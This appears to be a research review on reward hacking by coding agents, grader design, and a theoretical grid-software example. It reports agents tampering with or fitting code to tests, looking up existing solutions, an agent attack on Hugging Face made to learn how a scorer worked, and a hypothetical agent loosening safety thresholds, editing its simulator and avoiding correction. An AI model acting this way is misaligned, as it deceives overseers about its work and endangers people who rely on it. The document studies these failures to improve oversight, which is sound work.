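The strictest instructions told the agent to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. The loosest told it to follow the description and also to pass all the tests. Those two instructions conflicted, so an agent that passed was partly obeying one of them. The option to flag a task had a much smaller effect on Claude Opus 4.1 than on the two OpenAI models.

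Hiding the tests reduced the pass rate on wrong tests to nearly zero, which is close to true by construction, since an agent can hardly satisfy a wrong test it has never seen. Hiding them also made the agents worse at the original, solvable tasks. When Zhong and colleagues let agents read the tests but not change them, performance on the solvable tasks recovered. Agents could no longer pass by editing the tests, but they could still write code that fitted only those tests.

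Developers also create impossible tasks by accident. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) once misconfigured a cybersecurity evaluation so that nobody could solve it. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the model tried to cheat so persistently that it set off a security alert, though it did no damage. The OpenAI audits suggest that tasks with no fair solution are common in benchmarks, and training sets built the same way probably contain them too.

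In training, a task whose tests reject every honest solution does more harm than a wasted attempt, because the model can earn reward on it only by guessing or exploiting the tests. Repairing tests that reject correct work should therefore reduce exploitation as well as make the score more accurate.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes one such repair, an AI judge that explores each training task and decides whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. Compared with human labels, the judge was better at recognizing clear instructions (F1, a combined measure of misses and false alarms, of 91% to 95%) than matching tests (75% to 81%). Tasks that a model never solved were much more likely to be faulty than tasks it usually solved. After the team removed the tasks that the judge rejected, training gave better results on two benchmarks and about the same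 on SWE-bench Verified. The team did not report whether exploitation fell.

### Stumbling on a flaw and looking for one

An agent can pass a faulty test without trying to exploit it. For example, it may write half of a feature in good faith, and the tests may happen not to cover the other half. Better coverage should fix this, because the agent is not searching for gaps in the tests.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of coding agents' work passes visible tests but fails hidden ones. Its 30 large tasks range from a data-format reader to an operating system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware. Agents could run the visible tests, which checked each required feature separately. The hidden tests checked the same features in combination, as a user would need them. The specification already required these combinations, so a sound program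 would pass both sets.

Every model passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. The gap between the two pass rates grew with the size of the task. Each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program raised the 90th percentile of the gap by about 27 percentage points, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. The number of visible tests hardly changed with task size.

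| Length of reference program | Average lines | Average visible tests | Visible tests per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 5,100 | 53 | about 10 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13,800 | 66 | about 5 |
| Over 25,000 lines | 45,600 | 54 | about 1 |

The longest programs therefore had about a ninth as much testing per line as the shortest. Letting agents revise their programs for longer did not remove the difference, and in several settings the worst cases became worse. When all the candidates pass the visible tests, the results can't be used to choose a sound program over a brittle one.

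Zhao and colleagues call the difference between visible and hidden test results a "reward hacking gap", but the term is too broad. Some programs were deliberate attempts to satisfy the visible tests without doing the work. Others had parts that worked separately but not together, a failure that an honest but weak programmer could also produce. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which introduces a testbed for reward hacking, states that passing the visible tests while failing the hidden ones is not in itself evidence of hacking.

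*Countdown-Code* also counts confirmed hacking as a share of the solutions that pass the visible tests, instead of all attempts. Suppose a weak model passes on 10% of attempts and half of those passes are exploits, while a strong model passes on 90% of attempts and a tenth of those passes are exploits. The strong model exploits the tests more often over all attempts (9% against 5%), but less often among passes (10% against 50%). Changing the denominator can therefore reverse a comparison between generations of models.

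After closing the leaks it knew of in a set of training tasks, the Qwen team searched Qwen-Turbo's records on those tasks for active exploitation. Overall, 60% of attempts passed. Attempts that tampered with the tests or used weaknesses left in the environment passed less often, between 41% and 57% of the time depending on the method. Attempts in which the model found an existing solution instead of working one out made up only 4.3% of the total, but 72.3% of them passed.

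A small advantage matters in training because it compounds. Suppose each round multiplies the odds of a behaviour by its pass rate divided by the pass rate of all other attempts. Attempts that looked up a solution passed 72.3% of the time and the others passed 59.4%, so the odds of looking up a solution would rise by about 22% a round. The table shows how the outcome depends on the model's pass rate without lookups, if lookups still pass 72.3% of the time.

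| Pass rate without lookups | Rounds until half of all attempts are lookups |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 2 |
| 59.4% | about 16 |
| 70% | about 94 |

Under this model, if developers close a leak so that using it no longer increases reward, the behaviour fades during training. More capable AI models gain less from shortcuts on tasks they can already do, but developers usually train them on tasks they cannot yet do reliably, where shortcuts help most. The calculation assumes that looking up solutions caused the 12-point advantage, which may be wrong if Qwen-Turbo looked them up mainly on unusually easy or hard tasks.

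It is sometimes unclear whether an agent knew it was breaking a rule. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models described the action as wrong less than half the time and often as allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood. The evidence of deliberate interest in graders is stronger in one case, in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation. METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' written reasoning, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked.

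### Graders that check more than the final code

Tests check only the finished code, so they cannot distinguish a fix the agent worked out from one it found. The Qwen team added a monitor that examined the whole record of each attempt during training and reduced the reward when it detected a shortcut. The team compared models trained with and without the monitor on three benchmarks. The table gives the share of attempts that passed.

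| Benchmark | All passes, without → with monitor | Passes without a detected shortcut | Passes with a detected shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8% → 65.7% | 36.5% → 65.0% | 41.4% → 0.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5% → 67.2% | 50.7% → 66.3% | 23.8% → 0.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 54.0% → 50.4% | 33.4% → 50.3% | 20.6% → 0.1% |
| Average | 68.8% → 61.1% | 40.2% → 60.5% | 28.6% → 0.6% |

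Ranking the two models by ordinary pass rate would favor the one trained without the monitor on all three benchmarks, but that model passed much less often without a shortcut. The monitored model seems to have learned more real programming because taking shortcuts no longer earned it reward.

But the monitor was also used to label which passes in this table count as shortcuts, so the fall to 0.6% may partly mean that the model stopped taking the particular shortcuts the monitor could detect. Part of the fall is probably real, since the total pass rate fell too, but an independent review of the remaining passes would be better evidence.

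Zhong and colleagues tested two Claude models as graders by giving them records of passes on impossible tasks, which can be passed only by cheating. The models detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on the small problems but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks, which involve many files. Cheating is thus harder to detect after the fact in large projects, where visible tests also cover the least.

For web pages, the Qwen team compared graders that look at the code and screenshots with one that operates the page in a browser. With the graders that only looked, the model learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code, much like the padding in the legal answers. With the interactive grader, code length stayed stable and scores on test tasks were higher. The team then used the interactive grader to select the best of four answers for further training, and the model's score from human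 evaluators rose from 78 to 84. This last result has no comparison with the other graders, so it shows that the interactive grader is useful but not how much better it is than the others.

A smaller study of customer-service and shopping agents found a weaker effect. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) rewrote a grader's instructions using attempts whose true outcomes they knew. On the customer-service tasks, the new grader passed 11.5% of failed attempts, compared with 17.3% for a general-purpose grader. That difference came from only three attempts, and overall agreement with the true outcomes did not improve significantly.

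### Differences between generations of models

Studies that compare weaker and stronger models disagree, partly because they count different things.

| Source | What it counts | Result for stronger or newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Visible tests passed minus hidden tests passed | Smaller difference, but never zero |
| Zhong and colleagues | Passes on impossible tasks | Generally more, but fewer for newer Claude models than for Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
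| METR | Detected cheating on coding tasks | Highest rate of any public model for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| AISI | Attempts to cheat on cybersecurity tasks | No clear trend |

Zhao and colleagues' measure partly reflects ordinary incompetence, so it should shrink as models become better programmers. Impossible tasks remove that effect because honest skill doesn't help, so passing the tests depends on the model's willingness and ability to exploit them.

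Zhong and colleagues offer the cleanest comparison because they gave different generations of models the same tasks under nearly the same conditions. The newer Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 exploited the tests less than Claude Sonnet 3.7 did, while OpenAI's models improved less from one generation to the next. Developers' training choices probably explain these differences better than capability does. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so more recent models may behave differently.

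AISI reached a similar conclusion with newer models. It tested five from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all of them sometimes attempted to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rate for GPT-5.4 as 14.1%. AISI found no correlation between capability and the rate of attempts, and attributes the differences largely to how developers trained each model. The figures are lower bounds because AISI's automated monitor can miss attempts. They also come from cybersecurity tasks, where the model's job is to break into systems and it may overstep the limits of the task more easily.

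METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a newer model can be worse. But METR warns that the wording of the instructions and the evaluation set-up can also affect the rate, as they did in the experiments with impossible tasks.

### Whether graders can keep up

The evidence that better grading reduces exploitation comes mostly from before-and-after comparisons. A clear instruction, an option to stop, a read-only test and a monitor each reduced at least some kinds of exploitation, sometimes by a factor of ten or more. Better models can also help improve the tests. OpenAI says that AI agents now make it practical to inspect tasks in a depth that used to be too costly. Its AI-assisted review of SWE-bench Pro found the same broad problems as human engineers did, but called fewer tasks broken.

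*The Verification Horizon*, by contrast, argues that no fixed reward can remain effective as models improve, so developers have to keep rebuilding their graders. The Qwen team did this with its own monitor. After each stage of training, an AI reviewer examined recent attempts for new kinds of shortcut, and the team added the recurring ones to the monitor before the next stage. The fall from 28.6% to 0.6% is therefore evidence for a grader that people and AI reviewers kept updating. Benchmarks have also had to change, though more slowly. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro and retracted the recommendation within the same year.

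These two positions are compatible. Better graders reliably reduce the exploits their designers know about, and how long the benefit lasts depends on whether designers find new exploits before training makes them common. None of these studies gives good evidence that a grader can stop needing updates.

Even a low rate of shortcuts can matter when developers allow many attempts, as with the rare errors of reward models. Suppose a model cannot solve a task honestly, 0.56% of its attempts pass the tests by a shortcut, and the developer keeps whichever attempt passes. After 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one such pass is about 43%. At the 28.6% rate without the monitor, two attempts would give a chance of 49%.

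## A coding agent running a power grid: how much its objective must specify

When a coding agent exploits a benchmark's tests, the result is usually a misleading score. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine an electricity company that has a far more capable coding agent develop and maintain its grid software. G is a grid that supplies power safely. M is a score based on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which the software triggers when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. M improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

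The paper contains no experiment. It offers a proof about how much a designer would have to specify in advance to prevent such results.

### Random behaviour and misdirected competence

In the paper's model, an outcome is a full history of events, including every request, log and sensor reading. The designer's true reward gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The agent learns exactly how its environment works, then picks the policy (a complete plan of behaviour) with the highest expected proxy reward. Marklund and colleagues call both rewards consequentialist because they depend only on outcomes. A designer could instead reward actions, for example by training the agent to imitate human engineers, but only a reward for outcomes lets the designer ask for something nobody knows how to do, such as curing cancer.

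Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The contemporary value is the best a policy can achieve without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. Such a policy might do nothing, which leaves the grid as its human operators run it, or act at random, in which case it would struggle to get a single code change accepted. The primordial value is what results when a fully informed agent optimizes a reward unrelated to the designer's wishes. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between these two values.

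The second baseline can be much worse than the first. Suppose an agent can bring about 100 outcomes, only one of which is acceptable, and 90% of its possible policies lead to that outcome because most behaviour changes nothing important. A policy chosen at random then has a 90% chance of an acceptable outcome, while an agent that ranks the outcomes at random and brings about its top choice has a 1% chance.

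### The number of bits

The main theorem gives a lower limit on the information that the proxy must carry about the true reward if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/p) × [V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q))].

V is the safety threshold, and q is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. Each outcome has an average probability, over possible environments, that an agent aiming for it could attain it, and p is the highest of these averages. The expression in square brackets is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities V and q. The information is measured in bits, and if the agent constructs its proxy from a fixed-length message, the message must contain at least that many bits.

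With V = 0.5 and q = 0.01, the bracket is 0.5 × log₂ 50 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.505, or about 2.33 bits. If p is one in a million, the designer must convey at least 2.33 million bits.

| Baseline q | Highest chance of attaining any one outcome, p | Bits required, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | one in a thousand | 2,300 |
| 0.01 | one in a million | 2.3 million |
| 0.01 | one in a billion | 2.3 billion |
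| 0.0001 | one in a million | 5.6 million |

The requirement hardly depends on how bad arbitrary outcomes are, but it grows in proportion to 1/p. Marklund and colleagues explain this with a simplified case in which outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups and the environment determines the one group the agent can reach. The designer must write the proxy without knowing which group that will be, so the top-ranked outcome has to be acceptable in enough of the groups. For one group, raising the chance of an acceptable top outcome from 1% to 50% takes 2.33 bits. The designer has to supply that many bits for every group, although the agent will only ever use one.

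A file of 2.3 million bits is about 290 kilobytes, roughly the size of a short novel in plain text. Collecting that many bits from human feedback is harder, because a comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit. The largest dataset in the reward-model experiments of Aouad and colleagues has 300,000 comparisons, so it could supply at most about an eighth of the total.

Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger numbers for the grid. They write that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify, and that a designer might need millions or billions of them. The bracket measures the bits needed to pick out some acceptable outcome, but this estimate treats it as the length of a full description of an outcome. For the bracket to reach a terabyte at V = 0.5, q would have to be about 1 divided by 2 to the power of 16 trillion. A q that small may not be absurd, since almost no conceivable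 history of a grid's logs describes a working grid. But it is an extra assumption, and the conclusion that safe specification is impractical for the grid depends heavily on it and on p.

### Patches and the "Goldilocks" level of capability

The company could forbid the agent to loosen thresholds or edit the simulator. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can usually rule out a particular failure after identifying it, and that no single bad outcome is inevitable, but they object that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. If 1% of attainable outcomes are acceptable and the proxy ranks them arbitrarily, then each time a patch excludes the top-ranked bad outcome, the next one has only a 1% chance of being acceptable. The designer would need 99 patches on average. If the company then connects new equipment that makes different outcomes attainable, the old patches may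 not help.

The alternative is to limit the agent. In the earlier example with 100 outcomes, suppose the proxy gives each outcome a random score with a standard deviation of 1, plus one extra point if it is acceptable. This crude proxy ranks the acceptable outcome above a given unacceptable one only 76% of the time. The agent tries a number of policies at random and uses the one whose outcome scores highest.

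| Policies the agent can try | Chance of an acceptable outcome |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 95% |
| 10 | 80% |
| Unlimited | 8% |

Optimizing the crude proxy a little gives better results than random behaviour, but with more optimization the agent finds the rare policies that happen to score well despite leading to unacceptable outcomes.

Marklund and colleagues prove a general version that they call Goldilocks' Law. The designer penalizes the agent for its KL divergence from a random choice among the best uninformed policies. If some of these policies turn out better than others in the actual environment, then for any positive limit on information, some proxy within that limit beats the contemporary value at some level of optimization pressure. The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple k of the true reward plus normal noise. At low pressure λ, the gain is about λ × k × the variance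 of the true values of the best uninformed policies.

The gain may be tiny. If half the policies are worth 0.6 and half 0.4, the variance is 0.01, and with k = 0.1 and λ = 0.1 the agent gains about 0.0001. The theorem shows that a useful combination exists, but not how to find the best pressure for a proxy a company already has. It covers only one helpful kind of proxy, with normal noise. A KL penalty can fail when a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed.

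### Work that nobody measures

The grid agent's score omits the safety margin that the thresholds provide. Economists have studied this kind of omission in human jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model an employee who divides effort among several tasks. The employer observes signals that depend on this effort plus normal noise, and pays a wage that rises in proportion to the signals. The employee dislikes risk, so the employer has to compensate for noisy pay. The total value for both sides is

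B − C − ½ × r × (variance of pay),

where B is the benefit to the employer, C is the employee's cost of effort and r is the employee's aversion to risk.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use the example of paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills to teach what the tests cover. Some teachers also cheated. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve her rating. In factories, paying by the piece can lead workers to sacrifice quality for volume or to misuse shared machines.

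A two-task version shows what better measurement does. Suppose an engineer at the electricity company repairs faults, which the company measures, and inspects protective equipment, which it does not. On a fixed wage she does one unit of each. A unit of repairs is worth 1 to the company, and a unit of inspections is worth 1.5. Her risk aversion r is 1, and her disutility from doing x more repairs and y more inspections than she does on the fixed wage is (x² + y² + xy)/2. The xy term makes each task more tiring when she does more of the other. A bonus of a per measured repair raises her repairs by 4a/3 and lowers her inspections by 2a/3.

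The table compares a company that sets the best bonus for both tasks with one that forgets about inspections. The changes in total value are relative to a fixed wage.

| Error variance of the repair measure | Inspections, bonus set for both tasks | Change in total value | Inspections, bonus set for repairs alone | Change in total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.96 | +0.01 | 0.83 | −0.08 |
| 1 | 0.90 | +0.02 | 0.62 | −0.19 |
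| 0 | 0.83 | +0.04 | 0.33 | −0.33 |

As their measures of repairs improve, both companies raise the bonus, and the engineer neglects inspections more. The first company still benefits, because it accounts for that neglect when setting the bonus. The second loses more with each improvement. If a unit of inspections were worth 2, the best bonus would be zero however accurately the company measured repairs, because the loss on inspections would exactly cancel the gain on repairs. This illustrates a central result of Holmstrom and Milgrom, that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer can measure some of the work well.

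*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) characterizes a performance measure by its distortion and risk. In the example, random error in counting repairs makes the engineer's pay risky. The distortion comes from leaving out inspections and stays the same in every row of the table. It can matter even if an AI agent does not dislike risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that the conflict can arise without risk aversion when the employer cannot observe the benefit well enough to base pay on it.

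Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis also suggests remedies other than measuring everything. An employer can separate the tasks, giving one person the easily measured work with strong incentives and another person the rest. It can also restrict what employees may do, which they treat as a substitute for incentives when performance is hard to assess. The electricity company could therefore take the thresholds and the simulator away from the agent it scores on outages. Letting coding agents read the tests but not change them was a small example of such a restriction.

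### More tools, more unmeasured combinations

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask model to AI agents. An agent's work has N qualities, and the evaluation covers K of them, where K is smaller than N. The agent has limited effort. It gives each unevaluated quality a weight of (1 − λ)w, where w is the designer's weight for that quality and λ is how much the evaluation, rather than the designer's aims, drives the agent. (This λ is unrelated to the optimization pressure above.) An evaluated quality gets this weight plus λ times its weight in the evaluation.

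The evaluated qualities always gain relative to the others, so the agent puts too little effort into the unevaluated ones. Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is an equilibrium of any finite evaluation rather than a bug a designer can correct. "Hacking" is a strong word for this, since the model covers an honest agent that merely pays more attention to whatever earns credit.

They then argue that the problem worsens as agents get more tools. Each tool adds at least one quality, whether the agent used it correctly, and some pairs of tools add another, whether the agent combined them correctly. Suppose that a tenth of all pairs interact and the company can afford two checks per tool. With 10 tools, there are about 15 qualities, and the checks can cover them all. With 100 tools, there are 595 qualities and 200 checks, which cover 34%. With 1,000 tools, coverage is 4%. Coverage falls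 towards zero whenever spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. In SpecBench, visible tests are sparser for larger programs, which is a real case of checks failing to keep up with combinations.

Falling coverage does not prove growing harm, though Wang and Huang claim that both occur. Suppose the agent's work has four equally important qualities, and the level of each is the square root of its share of the agent's effort. The agent gives evaluated qualities a weight of 1 and the others a weight of one half.

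| Qualities evaluated, out of four | Total value (the best possible is 2) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.89 |
| 2 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 1.94 |
| 4 | 2.00 |

If the designer evaluates nothing, the agent follows the designer's aims in the right proportions. Evaluating one of the four qualities does the most damage, and the designer has to evaluate all four to undo it. If the designer evaluates four qualities out of 100, the agent loses only 1.7% of the possible value, and with four out of 1,000 it loses 0.2%.

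These mild results depend on the agent caring somewhat about every unevaluated quality. If it cares only about the evaluation (λ = 1, which Wang and Huang exclude), it loses 80% when four of 100 qualities are evaluated and 94% when four of 1,000 are. So the claim about tools is much more worrying for an agent with no aims beyond its score.

In Wang and Huang's model, one overall judgement of an agent's work can cover every quality at once if it weights the qualities correctly. Wang and Huang also reject this idea, arguing that a single score controls only one direction in the space of qualities. But the designer's objective in their model is itself a weighted sum of all the qualities, so an agent that maximized a score with the same weights would do exactly what the designer wants. Their own prediction method can help check the weights. Before deploying an agent, a developer can estimate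 the reward model's weight on each quality, compare it with the weight experts would give, and find the qualities the agent is likely to overdo or neglect.

Wang and Huang conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent would start putting effort into weakening the evaluation itself, as the grid agent does when it edits the simulator. Better evaluation might then not help, because the agent could degrade it faster than the designer improves it. They acknowledge that their analysis of this is only partial.

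### Two earlier theorems

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) model an agent that cares only about its score. Resources are limited, and the agent's reward mentions only some of the attributes a person values. They give conditions under which optimizing this incomplete reward indefinitely makes the person's total utility arbitrarily low, because the agent takes resources from everything the reward leaves out. They also find that the person can do better by updating the reward over time.

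In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, Skalse and colleagues (2022) asked whether a designer could choose a proxy that is safe to optimize without limit. They call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy raises expected proxy reward while lowering expected true reward. When the agent can choose any policy, including those that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only in trivial cases, where it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or where one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal.

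The geometry Karwowski and colleagues used for their stopping rule helps explain this result. From inside the solid of possible behaviours, the agent can step in every direction, so unless the two rewards point the same way, some step raises one and lowers the other. If the angle between them is 1°, only 1 in 180 of the directions that raise the proxy also lowers the true reward, but any such direction makes the proxy hackable. A more accurate proxy therefore makes harmful steps rarer but does not eliminate them. Useful unhackable proxies can exist if the agent has only a finite set of policies to choose from, which is another reason to restrict what it can do.

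### Testing the assumptions

The figure of 2.3 million bits depends on the rewards of different outcomes being independent, so that learning one blackout is bad gives no information about any other. People and reward models do generalize, so Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which the agent knows how outcomes divide into groups. Every outcome in a group has the same reward, and the rewards of different groups are independent. The formula is the same, except that p is now the highest chance that the agent can bring about some outcome in a given group.

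They argue that generalization would help little, because similar outcomes are probably about equally attainable. In the extreme case, either every outcome in a group is attainable or none is, and p stays at one in a million. But if a group contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, at least one is attainable 63% of the time. The requirement then falls from 2.3 million bits to 3.7.

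For the grid, a group of histories such as "the power stays on and the engineers keep control of the thresholds" may be closer to the second case, since a capable agent could bring about some version of it in almost any environment. But a weak lower limit does not prove that a few bits would be enough. The theorem assumes the agent already knows the boundaries of each group, while a real designer would have to convey them, and an agent that optimizes hard would look for histories that only technically qualify.

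The theorem also assumes that the agent fully optimizes its proxy. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that no trained model does this. A model has limited capacity, learns from finite data and stops training before it reaches the best solution, and any one of these is enough to prevent full optimization. Marklund and colleagues themselves note that developers usually deploy systems with their parameters frozen, and that these systems do not explicitly optimize an objective while in use. Whether these systems behave as if they did is an open question.

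Imperfect optimization might keep the grid agent short of the point where more optimization does harm, but it also means the agent may have learned something other than its objective. Maier and colleagues cite an image classifier that learned to associate insects with foliage and could fail on insects against other backgrounds. They argue that because nobody can write down the true goal mathematically, nobody can find in advance where further optimization becomes harmful, so developers should limit optimization on principle, by stopping early or restricting a model's size. This may be too pessimistic for tasks with known answers, where a developer can check whether the top-scoring answers are better, but an electricity company has no comparable set of blackouts to check against.

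The theorem's most important assumption is a fixed objective, meaning that the designer specifies the proxy once, before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues describe three ways to relax this: the designer can give feedback while watching the agent, the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and the agent can learn from the environment what the designer wants. They leave open, for future work, when such updating would prevent a catastrophe.

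In their simplified case, suppose the agent describes the outcome it intends to bring about and asks for approval before acting. It only has to ask about outcomes within its reach, so if 1% of them are acceptable, it needs about 100 questions on average, and the designer supplies at most about 100 bits instead of 2.3 million. This works like patching, except that the designer rejects bad outcomes before they happen.

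Online learning of this kind requires the agent to describe the outcome honestly and accept the designer's answer. It also requires the designer to recognize the danger in a proposal that may read as "fewer unnecessary shutdowns". Maier and colleagues argue that strong optimization favours systems that resist correction, because correction gets in the way of a high score, though they acknowledge that other researchers dispute how inevitable this is. An agent that would edit a simulator to protect its score could have the same reason to avoid asking the designer.
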